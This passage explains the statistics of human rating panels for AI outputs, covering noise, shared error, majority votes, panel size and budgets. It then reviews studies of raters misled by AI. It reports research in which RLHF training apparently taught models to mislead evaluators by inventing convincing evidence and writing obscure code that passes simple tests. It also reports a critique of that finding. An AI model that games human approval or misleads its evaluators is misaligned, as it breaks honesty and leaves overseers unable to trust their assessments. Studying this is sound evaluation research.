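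## Calculating what more raters will fix

A noise audit estimates how much raters vary, and a known-answer test estimates the errors they share. Before paying for a larger panel, a developer can use both figures to work out how accurate it would be.

### Averaging several ratings

As in the error equation, rater i's error on an output is b + dᵢ, where b is now the shared error of the whole pool and dᵢ is that rater's own deviation from it. If the developer averages the ratings of n raters, then

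error of the average = b + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

Now square this and take the mean over all the panels the developer might have drawn. As before, b² stays and the cross term vanishes. The last part is the squared sum of the dᵢ, divided by n². Multiplying out that sum gives n squares, each worth system noise² on average, plus products of different raters' deviations, such as d₁d₂. If the raters are independent, one rater's harshness tells us nothing about the next rater's, and the products average zero. That leaves n × system noise² / n², so

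expected squared error = shared error² + system noise² / n

Suppose the shared error on an answer is 1.0 point, and the standard deviations of level, pattern and occasion noise are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.8. Their squares are 0.36, 1.44 and 0.64, which add up to 2.44.

| Ratings averaged | Squared error, each from a different rater | Squared error, all from one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 2.44 = 3.44 | 3.44 |
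| 5 | 1 + 0.49 = 1.49 | 2.93 |
| 25 | 1 + 0.10 = 1.10 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 | 2.81 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 2.80 |

Going from one rater to five reduces the squared error by 1.95, but adding twenty more reduces it by only 0.39. No panel from this pool can get the squared error below 1, which is the contribution of the error the raters share. With three raters, noise contributes 0.81, less than the shared error does, so adding any number of raters beyond three can't halve the squared error.

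The last column shows why repeat ratings are a poor substitute for new raters. Asking one person again averages out only the occasion noise. Their general severity and individual tastes affect every rating, so the squared error can't fall below 1 + 0.36 + 1.44 = 2.80. Even getting close to that limit assumes the rater has forgotten their earlier answers. With a budget of ten ratings, ten raters judging once give a squared error of 1.24, while five raters judging twice give 1.42.

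A developer who has reference judgments can also work backwards from measured errors to estimate system noise and shared error. Suppose the mean squared error is 3.44 for single ratings and 1.49 for averages of five. The difference, 1.95, must be four-fifths of the system noise squared, because averaging five ratings leaves one-fifth of it. The system noise squared is therefore 2.44, and the remaining 1.00 is shared error. Mistakes in the reference judgments will inflate the estimate of shared error.

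Medical labelling provides an example of such a floor. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), a crowd gave about 41 opinions on each test clip, and the researchers compared the combined label with a consensus of experts. They estimated that seven opinions per clip would have been just as accurate. Clips showing separate bright streaks, called discrete B-lines, made up 75% of the remaining disagreements between the crowd and the expert consensus. Individual experts also disagreed with the consensus most often on those clips, so some of the remaining error may be in the consensus.

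### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Another way to describe the limit is to ask how many independent raters would be as precise as the panel. Let v be the variance of a rater's errors across outputs, and r the correlation between two raters' errors. The average of n raters then has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent raters would have v/n, so

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

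With a correlation of only 0.1, ten raters are worth 5.3 independent raters, fifty are worth 8.5 and five hundred are worth 9.8. As the number of raters grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no panel with this correlation is worth more than ten independent raters.

It may seem odd that raters who never meet can have correlated errors. But if they all overrate long answers and underrate short ones, their errors will rise and fall together from one answer to the next. The correlation is the output-specific shared error in another form. If the shared errors have a variance of s² across outputs, then

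r = s² / (s² + system noise²)

Substituting this into the formula for the variance of the average, with v = s² + system noise², gives s² + system noise²/n, which is the averaging formula again.

To check this with the earlier figures, suppose the shared errors average zero over all outputs but have a variance of 1, and the system noise squared is still 2.44. The correlation is 1/3.44, or 0.29, so 25 raters are worth 3.13 independent ones. Dividing the total variance of 3.44 by 3.13 gives 1.10, the same as before. A developer who counted the shared error twice, by adding 1 to 2.44/3.13, would get 1.78 and conclude that the panel was much worse than it is.

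The effective number leaves out the average bias. If every rater scores every answer one point too high and their other errors are unrelated, the correlation is zero and 25 raters count as 25, yet their average is still a point too high. A calculation based on r therefore needs the square of the average bias added to it. (Correlations between particular pairs of raters also leave out level noise. And raters who confer can have a higher r than the formula gives, since a whole panel may follow one persuasive member.)

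Most published estimates are for panels of language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and measured their errors against the majority vote of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. Sets of ten labels from the human crowd were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset.

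People's errors may well be less alike than these models' errors, but the human figures understate how similar people's errors are. The reference answers came from the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. The remaining correlation among the human labels arises because people disagree more about some sentences than others.

Correlated errors can also distort significance tests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. When ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, treating their 1,000 votes as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. The paper's alternative test counts each pair once. The same precaution makes sense for human panels, because a misleading pair can push many raters toward the same error.

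### Majority votes

Many developers take a majority vote instead of an average, and the floor then works differently. Suppose 40% of a pool would wrongly approve an answer. With approval coded as 1 and rejection as 0, the average of many votes settles at 0.4, although the correct value is 0. A majority vote rounds this down to 0 and removes the error. If 60% would wrongly approve the answer, a majority vote rounds the average up to 1, which increases the error from 0.6 to 1.

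The French mathematician Condorcet described both cases in 1785. If eleven independent raters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. The sum is about 75%. For raters who are each right 40% of the time, it is about 25%.

| Raters | Each right 60% of the time on every output | Each right 40% of the time on every output | Each right 70% of the time on four outputs in five, and 20% on the fifth |
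|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the panel grows, provided that one of two options is correct, each voter has a better than even chance of choosing it, and voters make their mistakes independently. A developer could easily misapply the theorem, as the last column of the table shows. The raters there are right 60% of the time overall, like those in the first column, and panels of up to eleven perform almost identically in the two columns. But on one output in five, most of the pool is wrong, so the majority's accuracy can never exceed 80%. The theorem requires raters to be right more often than not on each output, not just overall.

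Kohli measured how far a panel of nine AI judges fell short of the accuracy the theorem predicts. With the same individual error rates but independent errors, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. It was 72.0% accurate, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone improved the panel's accuracy.

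Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, because Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those that had divided people most. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Methods of combining the votes that gave more weight to accurate judges, or estimated each judge's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap.

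### Reliability and the Spearman–Brown formula

Studies often justify the size of a panel by its reliability, the share of the variance in its average ratings that comes from differences between outputs. If ρ is the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n:

reliability of the average = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) had crowdworkers rate the creativity of drawings made by AI models and by people, collecting twelve ratings per drawing. Individual raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. If that is the reliability of one rating, the formula gives 12 × 0.25/(1 + 11 × 0.25) = 0.80 for the average of twelve, which matches the intraclass correlation they reported. Reaching 0.90 would take 27 raters.

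This calculation is useful for planning, but like the agreement coefficients, it can't show whether the ratings are accurate. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write a rating as the sum of the output's true value, an error specific to the output, an error specific to the rater and a momentary error. Averaging over many raters removes the last two but leaves the sum of the true value and the output's own error, both of which vary between outputs. In classical test theory, only variation in the true value counts towards reliability, but a coefficient calculated from ratings alone also counts variation in the output's own error.

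This could matter for the creativity ratings. When the researchers trained an automated scorer on the human ratings, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the amount of ink in the drawing. A drawing with more ink may express a more developed idea, or it may simply impress people, and the ratings would be equally reliable either way.

The Spearman–Brown formula uses the correlation between raters' scores, while the effective number of raters depends on the correlation between their errors. A developer would like the scores to be highly correlated and the errors to have a low correlation, but needs reference judgments to measure the correlation between errors.

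### Drawing raters from several pools

Shared error depends on the pool of raters, so changing the pool can change which errors average out. Suppose one pool overrates an answer by two points and another underrates it by one. Each error is shared within its pool. If a developer draws raters from both pools, part of the error becomes a difference between raters, which averaging can reduce.

The table gives the expected squared error for panels of 30, with a system noise squared of 2.44 within each pool.

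| Shared errors of the two pools | 30 raters from the first | 30 from the second | 15 from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −1 | 4.08 | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| +2 and +2 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| +2 and 0 | 4.08 | 0.08 | 1.08 |

In the first row, the pools' leanings partly cancel, and the mixed panel beats both other panels. In the second, the pools make the same mistake, so mixing them does not help. In the third, the second pool has no shared error on this answer, and the mixed panel does worse than that pool would alone. If the first pool were ordinary users, the second were pharmacists, and both were judging a claim about drug interactions, adding the users would make the ratings worse.

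With equal numbers of raters from g pools, chosen at random from a wider range of possible pools, the formula becomes

expected squared error = (error common to all pools)² + variance between pools / g + system noise² / n

where the noise is again measured within each pool. Hiring more people reduces the last term, and recruiting from more pools reduces the middle one. Neither affects the first.

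AI judges again give an idea of the sizes involved, if each developer's family of models is treated as a pool. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model-prompt combinations to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. At those rates, an unlimited number of judges from one family would be worth 1.9 independent judges, and one judge from each of an unlimited number of families would be worth 2.9. Drawing on more families would help, but most of the correlation would remain. Family made even less difference in Kohli's panel, where each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different developers.

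The best-known attempt to recruit a varied human pool for judging chatbots is DICES, a collection of safety ratings that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and all of them rated every conversation. After removing 19 for careless work, the researchers had 104 ratings per conversation. (Another part has 990 conversations and draws its raters from both India and the United States.)

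A safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five more experts checked the label. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' label on 34% of the conversations. The crowd said safe and the experts said unsafe on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

Noise can't explain such a lopsided difference. With 104 raters, the standard error of the share voting "unsafe" is at most five percentage points, so a larger crowd from the same pool would change the verdict only on conversations where the vote was close. The scoring rule doesn't explain it either, since a rater's yes to any one of 16 questions counted as an "unsafe" vote, which should have made the crowd stricter. Recruiting people of different ages and ethnic groups evidently didn't produce a panel that judged safety as the experts did.

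Whether the crowd was mistaken depends on the standard used to judge it. The experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so if the ratings are meant to enforce those guidelines, the 30% looks like a large shared error. Aroyo and colleagues avoid calling the differences bias because they want the data to represent how a varied public sees safety. For that purpose, six experts from one company would be the unrepresentative group.

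### More outputs or more raters per output

A developer with money for 1,000 ratings could have one person judge each of 1,000 outputs, or ten people judge each of 100. If the aim is to get individual ratings right, the averaging formula gives the benefit of each extra rater. An estimate of a model's average score also depends on the sample of outputs.

Let N be the number of outputs and K the number of raters per output. When new raters judge every output, the random part of the squared error in the model's average score is

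variance between outputs / N + system noise² / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest when every rating goes to a new output. If the same K raters judge everything, however, their general severity doesn't average out over outputs:

level noise² / K + variance between outputs / N + (pattern noise² + occasion noise²) / (N × K)

The next table uses the earlier noise figures and a variance between outputs of 4.

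| How 1,000 ratings are spent | New raters for every output | Same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs, 1 rater each | 0.006 | 0.366 |
| 200 outputs, 5 raters each | 0.022 | 0.094 |
| 100 outputs, 10 raters each | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| 50 outputs, 20 raters each | 0.082 | 0.100 |

If each item gets new raters, one rating per item is clearly best. If the same raters score every item, using one rater is worst, and ten raters are better than five or twenty. Level noise cancels if the same people score two models and the developer looks only at the difference between the scores. But a rater's preference for one model's style doesn't cancel, and the emoji ratings showed that it can change which model ranks first.

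Rating more outputs can also reduce an error that adding raters can't. Errors that raters share on a particular output partly cancel in a model's average score as the number of outputs grows, although each rating is as wrong as before. The raters' average bias on that model's outputs remains. If the model writes long answers and the rater pool overrates length, testing the model on more prompts won't remove that bias from its score.

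*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, with equal budgets, rankings were consistently more stable when one rater judged each of n documents than when two raters judged each of n/2 documents.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), by Homan, Korn and other researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, reached a different conclusion for some measures. The researchers used existing human ratings to simulate a large rater pool and two models, one that matched the pool exactly and one that was slightly worse. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. By convention, a result is significant if the p-value is below 0.05. When they scored models by their average distance from the raters' mean, tests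 with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. When they counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items was a better use of money than adding raters.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this to ratings that fall into categories, such as safe, unsafe and unsure. For every dataset they tested, at least one measure could separate the two models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. In the simulation based on DICES, comparing the most common verdicts needed 1,000 ratings with one rater per conversation, while comparing the full distribution of verdicts needed 500 ratings with 80 raters per conversation.

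One rating per conversation can't distinguish a conversation that everybody considers safe from one that 60% consider safe. A few ratings aren't much better, because three raters drawn from an evenly split pool will still agree unanimously one time in four. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found that "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts were close to evenly split in about a quarter of its chatbot conversations. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, therefore advise developers to add items if they care about the majority's verdict, and raters if they care about the range of opinion.

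These budgets are only rough guides. The 1,000-rating figure comes from simulations in which the worse model was much worse, with random noise making up 30% of its response probabilities. At 80 ratings per conversation, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations. Six can be enough in a simulation where the worse model is equally noisy in every conversation. But a real chatbot might be unsafe only on medical questions, and six conversations could easily include none of those.

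### Tracking raters across outputs

The earlier simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). They created thousands of simulated datasets by drawing conversations and raters at random, with replacement, from DICES. In one version, they drew a new set of raters for each conversation. In the other, they drew one set of raters and used those people's ratings for every conversation, so a lenient rater remained lenient throughout.

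Keeping track of raters increased the p-values. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy against the most common verdict rose from 0.019 to 0.045, which is barely significant. When the simulated models were more alike, with 20% of the worse one's responses altered instead of 30%, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 ratings without tracking, but not at any number of ratings up to 50,000 with it.

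The second test used a dataset of social media comments labelled for toxicity, in which the same small group had labelled every comment in a batch of 20. Once the simulation kept these groups together, the smallest sufficient budget rose from 500 ratings to 2,500 on four of the eight measures and from 500 to 1,000 on three others. The fivefold increase is approximate, because the researchers tried only nine budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. For example, true thresholds of 500 and 1,100 would produce the same results, although the increase would be little more than double.

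The effect is in the direction that the table of 1,000 ratings suggests. A developer who plans a study as if all the ratings were independent will probably buy too few ratings or recruit too few raters.

### Repeatable but wrong

All these studies measure repeatability, meaning whether another sample of raters and outputs would lead to the same conclusion, not whether that conclusion is true. The simulations define a perfect model as one that responds exactly as the rater pool does, including the pool's mistakes, so a model that corrected those mistakes would count as worse. Homan and colleagues note that their tests estimate only sampling error and don't account for an unrepresentative sample.

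The same is true of a much larger study with real raters. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems from 1,915 speakers of Indian languages. The ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters and about 1,000 sentences, meaning that it had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from the full dataset. If all 1,915 people had been too impressed by a lively voice to notice mispronounced words, the smaller samples would have reproduced that error.

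Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) show in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that one rater can rank two models correctly while a panel of three reverses the order. They also prove that when a question has a true answer that nobody has recorded, no finite panel is guaranteed to give a model the correct score.

Suppose two automated checkers label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Every human rater is right on 80 easy answers. On the other 20, a fluent style misleads people, and each rater is right only 40% of the time. Checker A makes five mistakes, all on the easy answers. Checker B makes ten mistakes on the easy answers and gets all 20 difficult ones wrong.

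| What the checkers are compared with | Checker A's expected score | Checker B's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 95% | 70% |
| One rater | 83% | 82% |
| Majority of three raters | 82% | 83% |
| Majority of eleven raters | 80% | 85% |
| Majority of unlimited raters | 75% | 90% |

On the difficult answers, checker B makes the same mistake as most people, and a larger panel makes that mistake more consistently. A single rater sometimes disagrees with the pool's majority, often enough here to keep checker A narrowly ahead. With eleven raters, the developer would choose checker B, and would probably choose it again if they repeated the study with eleven different raters.

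## When an AI's answer misleads the whole panel

In the example of the two checkers, a fluent style misled most raters on the same 20 answers, so a bigger panel was more likely to choose the wrong checker. Something similar can happen whenever people judge a persuasive AI system, because even raters who never meet read the same argument, often lack the same specialist knowledge, and may all expect the system to be right.

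Suppose 50 people separately check the answer that wrongly says ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. They all see the same confident explanation of how the two drugs work. None of them is a pharmacist, and each has just read 30 accurate answers from the same chatbot. The answer can influence them all, even though working separately stops them from influencing one another.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is more general: people favour information that supports what they already believe. A rater who trusts the chatbot might show both by accepting the claim about ibuprofen and then looking mainly for web pages that agree with it.

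Deferring to an AI can also be sensible for each rater and still make the panel useless. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, while each rater working alone has a 70% chance of being right on every question, with independent errors. The AI is right and a given rater wrong on 27% of questions (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse is true on 7% (0.1 × 0.7). The AI is therefore right in 79% of their disagreements, so a rater who wants to be accurate should defer to it. But if all the raters on a panel of eleven do this, the panel approves every one of the AI's errors. A majority vote based on their own judgments would have caught 92% of those errors.

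### Wrong answers that win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to notice. The study used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests.

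For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. The table gives the share of outputs that evaluators approved on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

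| Task | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives the rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved about 60% more wrong outputs in each case.

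The trained reading model was better at inventing convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

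Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward model, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain these results. Reduced effort can't either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. Five raters who each skim a passage for three minutes, guided by the same misleading argument, may all miss the sentence that refutes it.

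### What an average approval rate leaves out

A panel's majority verdict on an output depends on the share of raters misled by that output, not on the average share across all outputs. If each wrong program had fooled 47.9% of evaluators, a large panel would have rejected them all.

Suppose instead that everyone in the pool approved the same 47.9% of the wrong programs and rejected the rest. A panel of any size would then approve 47.9% of them. If slightly more than half the pool approved each of about 96% of the wrong programs, and nobody approved the rest, the average would be the same, but the majority of a large panel would approve about 96%. Without approval rates for each program, we can't tell where a large panel's error rate would fall between zero and about 96%.

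For the reading answers, the average does set a minimum. A panel does best if everyone approves some share s of the wrong answers and just under half the pool approves each of the others. Then

s + (1 − s) × 0.5 = 0.651

which gives s = 0.30. Even an unlimited panel would therefore approve at least 30% of the wrong answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model. For the general reward model, the minimum is 40%. Before training, both minimums were zero.

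Wen and colleagues don't report approval rates for individual questions, but their programming data show that correctness wasn't the only thing that made evaluators agree. Two evaluators' judgments of the same program had a correlation of 0.63, while an evaluator's judgment and the program's actual correctness had a correlation of 0.49. If correctness were the only source of agreement, two evaluators' judgments would have a correlation of 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. Passing simple tests is a likely influence, because passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, higher than the 0.49 for correctness.

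After allowing for correctness, the correlation between two evaluators is (0.63 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24), or about 0.51. If their errors are this correlated, an unlimited number of evaluators would provide only about as much information as two independent ones. This rough estimate comes from ten students and assumes that both published correlations describe individual judgments, but it suggests that hiring more students who write the same simple tests would catch few additional bugs.

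### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training set-up may have caused much of the effect. The code cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

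Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. Next, they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy barely improved, but the original pattern didn't return, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

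*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers cut long texts during training. They also say that they withheld the passages on purpose, to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long source.

The critique tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. It weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such misleading models, but the evaluators did approve the wrong outputs they saw. That finding matters more for choosing a panel's size, wherever the misleading outputs came from.

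### Checking an adviser that is usually right

An AI can mislead people without special training in persuasion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found this in *Confirmation Bias* with an ordinary version of GPT-4. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 advised them and was right on 36 of the questions. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

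For each question, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, read the adviser's answer and explanation, and gave a new estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final estimate. About half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up when checking its answer.

Final accuracy was 73% with the guidance and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who had skipped the research and copied the adviser would have scored 75%. The guidance may have failed partly because it was poor. For the questions the adviser got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to help.

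Participants became more confident in the adviser's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant, unable to settle a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others found no evidence against the answer and took that as confirmation.

That inference can be reasonable. Suppose a participant thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. Finding nothing should raise the probability to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. But if ten people research a wrong answer, three should find the contradiction and lose nearly all confidence in it, bringing the group's average down to 57%. If average confidence rises instead, people are probably giving weak support too much weight or finding misleading material, and either problem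 could affect a whole panel.

### Did the errors fall on the same questions?

Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer divided by the probability given to the wrong one. Zero means 50% confidence in the correct answer, and higher values mean more. Using a statistical model, they estimated a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants.

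Participants gave the correct answer a probability of about two-thirds, averaged over their estimates before the advice and after the research. This probability falls to 46% for a question one standard deviation harder than average and rises to 82% for a question one standard deviation easier. It falls only to 60% for a participant one standard deviation worse than average and rises only to 73% for one who is better by the same amount. The variance between questions was almost nine times the variance between participants.

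This suggests that the question mattered much more than the person answering it. But the estimate combines judgments from before and after the advice, so it includes the questions' ordinary difficulty as well as any effect of the adviser. It also leaves out variation from different people finding different questions hard. And it measures confidence, not accuracy, so it can't show how many questions a majority of participants got wrong.

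The spread of final scores also suggests that errors were not scattered evenly over the questions. If everyone had copied the adviser, all the scores would have been 75%, with a standard deviation of zero. If each person's chance of being right had been 74% on every question, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of √(0.74 × 0.26/48) = 0.063. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only 0.04 in the group without guidance, which is smaller than evenly scattered errors would usually produce.

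We can use this to estimate what a larger panel would have done. Let p be the share of the pool that would get a particular question right. Provided that people who do well on some questions don't tend to do badly on others, the average of p(1 − p) over the questions can be at most 48 × 0.04² = 0.077. The case most favourable to a majority vote then looks like this (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding):

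| Share of questions | Share of the pool that is right | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | Everyone | Right |
| 31% | Just over half | Right |
| 11% | No one | Wrong |

An unlimited panel would score 89% in this case, getting about five of the 48 questions wrong. If just under half the pool were right on the closely divided questions, the panel's score would fall to 59%. These figures are approximate because the standard deviation of 0.04 is rounded and comes from about 50 people. The group with guidance had a standard deviation of 0.06, which is too large for the same calculation to set a useful limit. Publishing the share of participants who got each question right would let readers calculate an unlimited panel's score directly.

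The researchers also had ten people answer the questions without AI advice. They averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%. The group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random, but the comparison suggests that the adviser made people's scores more alike without making their answers more accurate.

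### Answering what you know and deferring otherwise

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that questioning the model closely had helped participants.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a different pattern for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This suggests they may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

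A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided judgment, without anyone detecting a flaw in an argument. Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 questions. A person knows the answers to 30, including ten that the model gets wrong, and would have to guess the other 70. Alone, that person would score about 65. By answering the 30 and deferring on the rest, they score 85. The advantage over the model disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

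A larger panel could remove the advantage even sooner. Suppose that on each of the model's 25 mistakes, 40% of raters know the right answer and the other 60% defer to the model. A single rater still scores 85 on average, but a large panel voting by majority scores only 75, because on each mistake the raters who defer outvote those who know the answer.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy, because harder questions might have led to both longer conversations and more errors. The pattern also didn't appear for QuALITY, where participants had too little time to read the whole story and so could rarely have known the answer themselves. But Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment shows that talking to a model isn't enough. Its 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5 freely and reached 71% accuracy, while the model alone scored 75%.

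### How a good record makes mistakes more persuasive

A newer experiment separates the effect of an argument from the effect of trusting its source. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant built on GPT-4.5. The assistant argued for the correct answer in the first four discussions with some students, and for the wrong answer in every discussion with the others. Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion, while others received no feedback.

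In one version with 420 students, the assistant used the fifth discussion to argue against a correct answer in which students had an average confidence of 95%. Other students saw only a one-line hint stating the wrong answer. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

| Form of advice | Feedback | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
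| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to whether students believed it. With feedback, students learned to distrust a bad assistant but also became more likely to believe a good one when it was wrong. This is a problem for raters who check a system that rarely makes mistakes, because they will mostly learn from accurate feedback to trust it. Conversations were also much more persuasive than hints, which suggests that the arguments themselves misled people.

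Knowledge gave students some protection against being misled. In two earlier versions, the first discussion covered a question the student felt confident about. When the assistant disagreed with the student, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the questions students felt least sure about, the assistant was no more persuasive when it was right.

If the 67% applied to every question, a majority vote would make the panel's verdict worse. But each student discussed a question chosen from their own answers, so the average again can't show how many questions would have misled most students. The assistant could also make different arguments to different students because each had a separate conversation. Raters who all read the same answer might make more similar mistakes. Most people got certain questions wrong even without AI. In a pretest with 90 students,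 accuracy ranged from 19% to 88% across questions.

### When people resist wrong advice

People don't always defer to AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public identify a military target and then reconsider after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, possibly because of their training, though the researchers say they can't prove this. They also warn that rejecting good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft. A panel prone to that mistake would need help recognising when the AI is right.

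Expertise and a personal stake in the task may partly explain why some studies find automation bias and others don't. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing realistic work, while five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge. The experts may have resisted the bias because they knew more or because they cared more about the result, and this comparison can't separate the two.

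The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. People corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and those who felt more favourable towards AI also corrected fewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to be a paper on the same experiment, found that the less enthusiastic half of those surveyed were more accurate. Attitudes vary from rater to rater, so a larger panel can average out individual differences, though its judgments will still reflect the pool's typical attitude. Adding raters won't fix a form that makes corrections tedious, because the form affects everyone who uses it.

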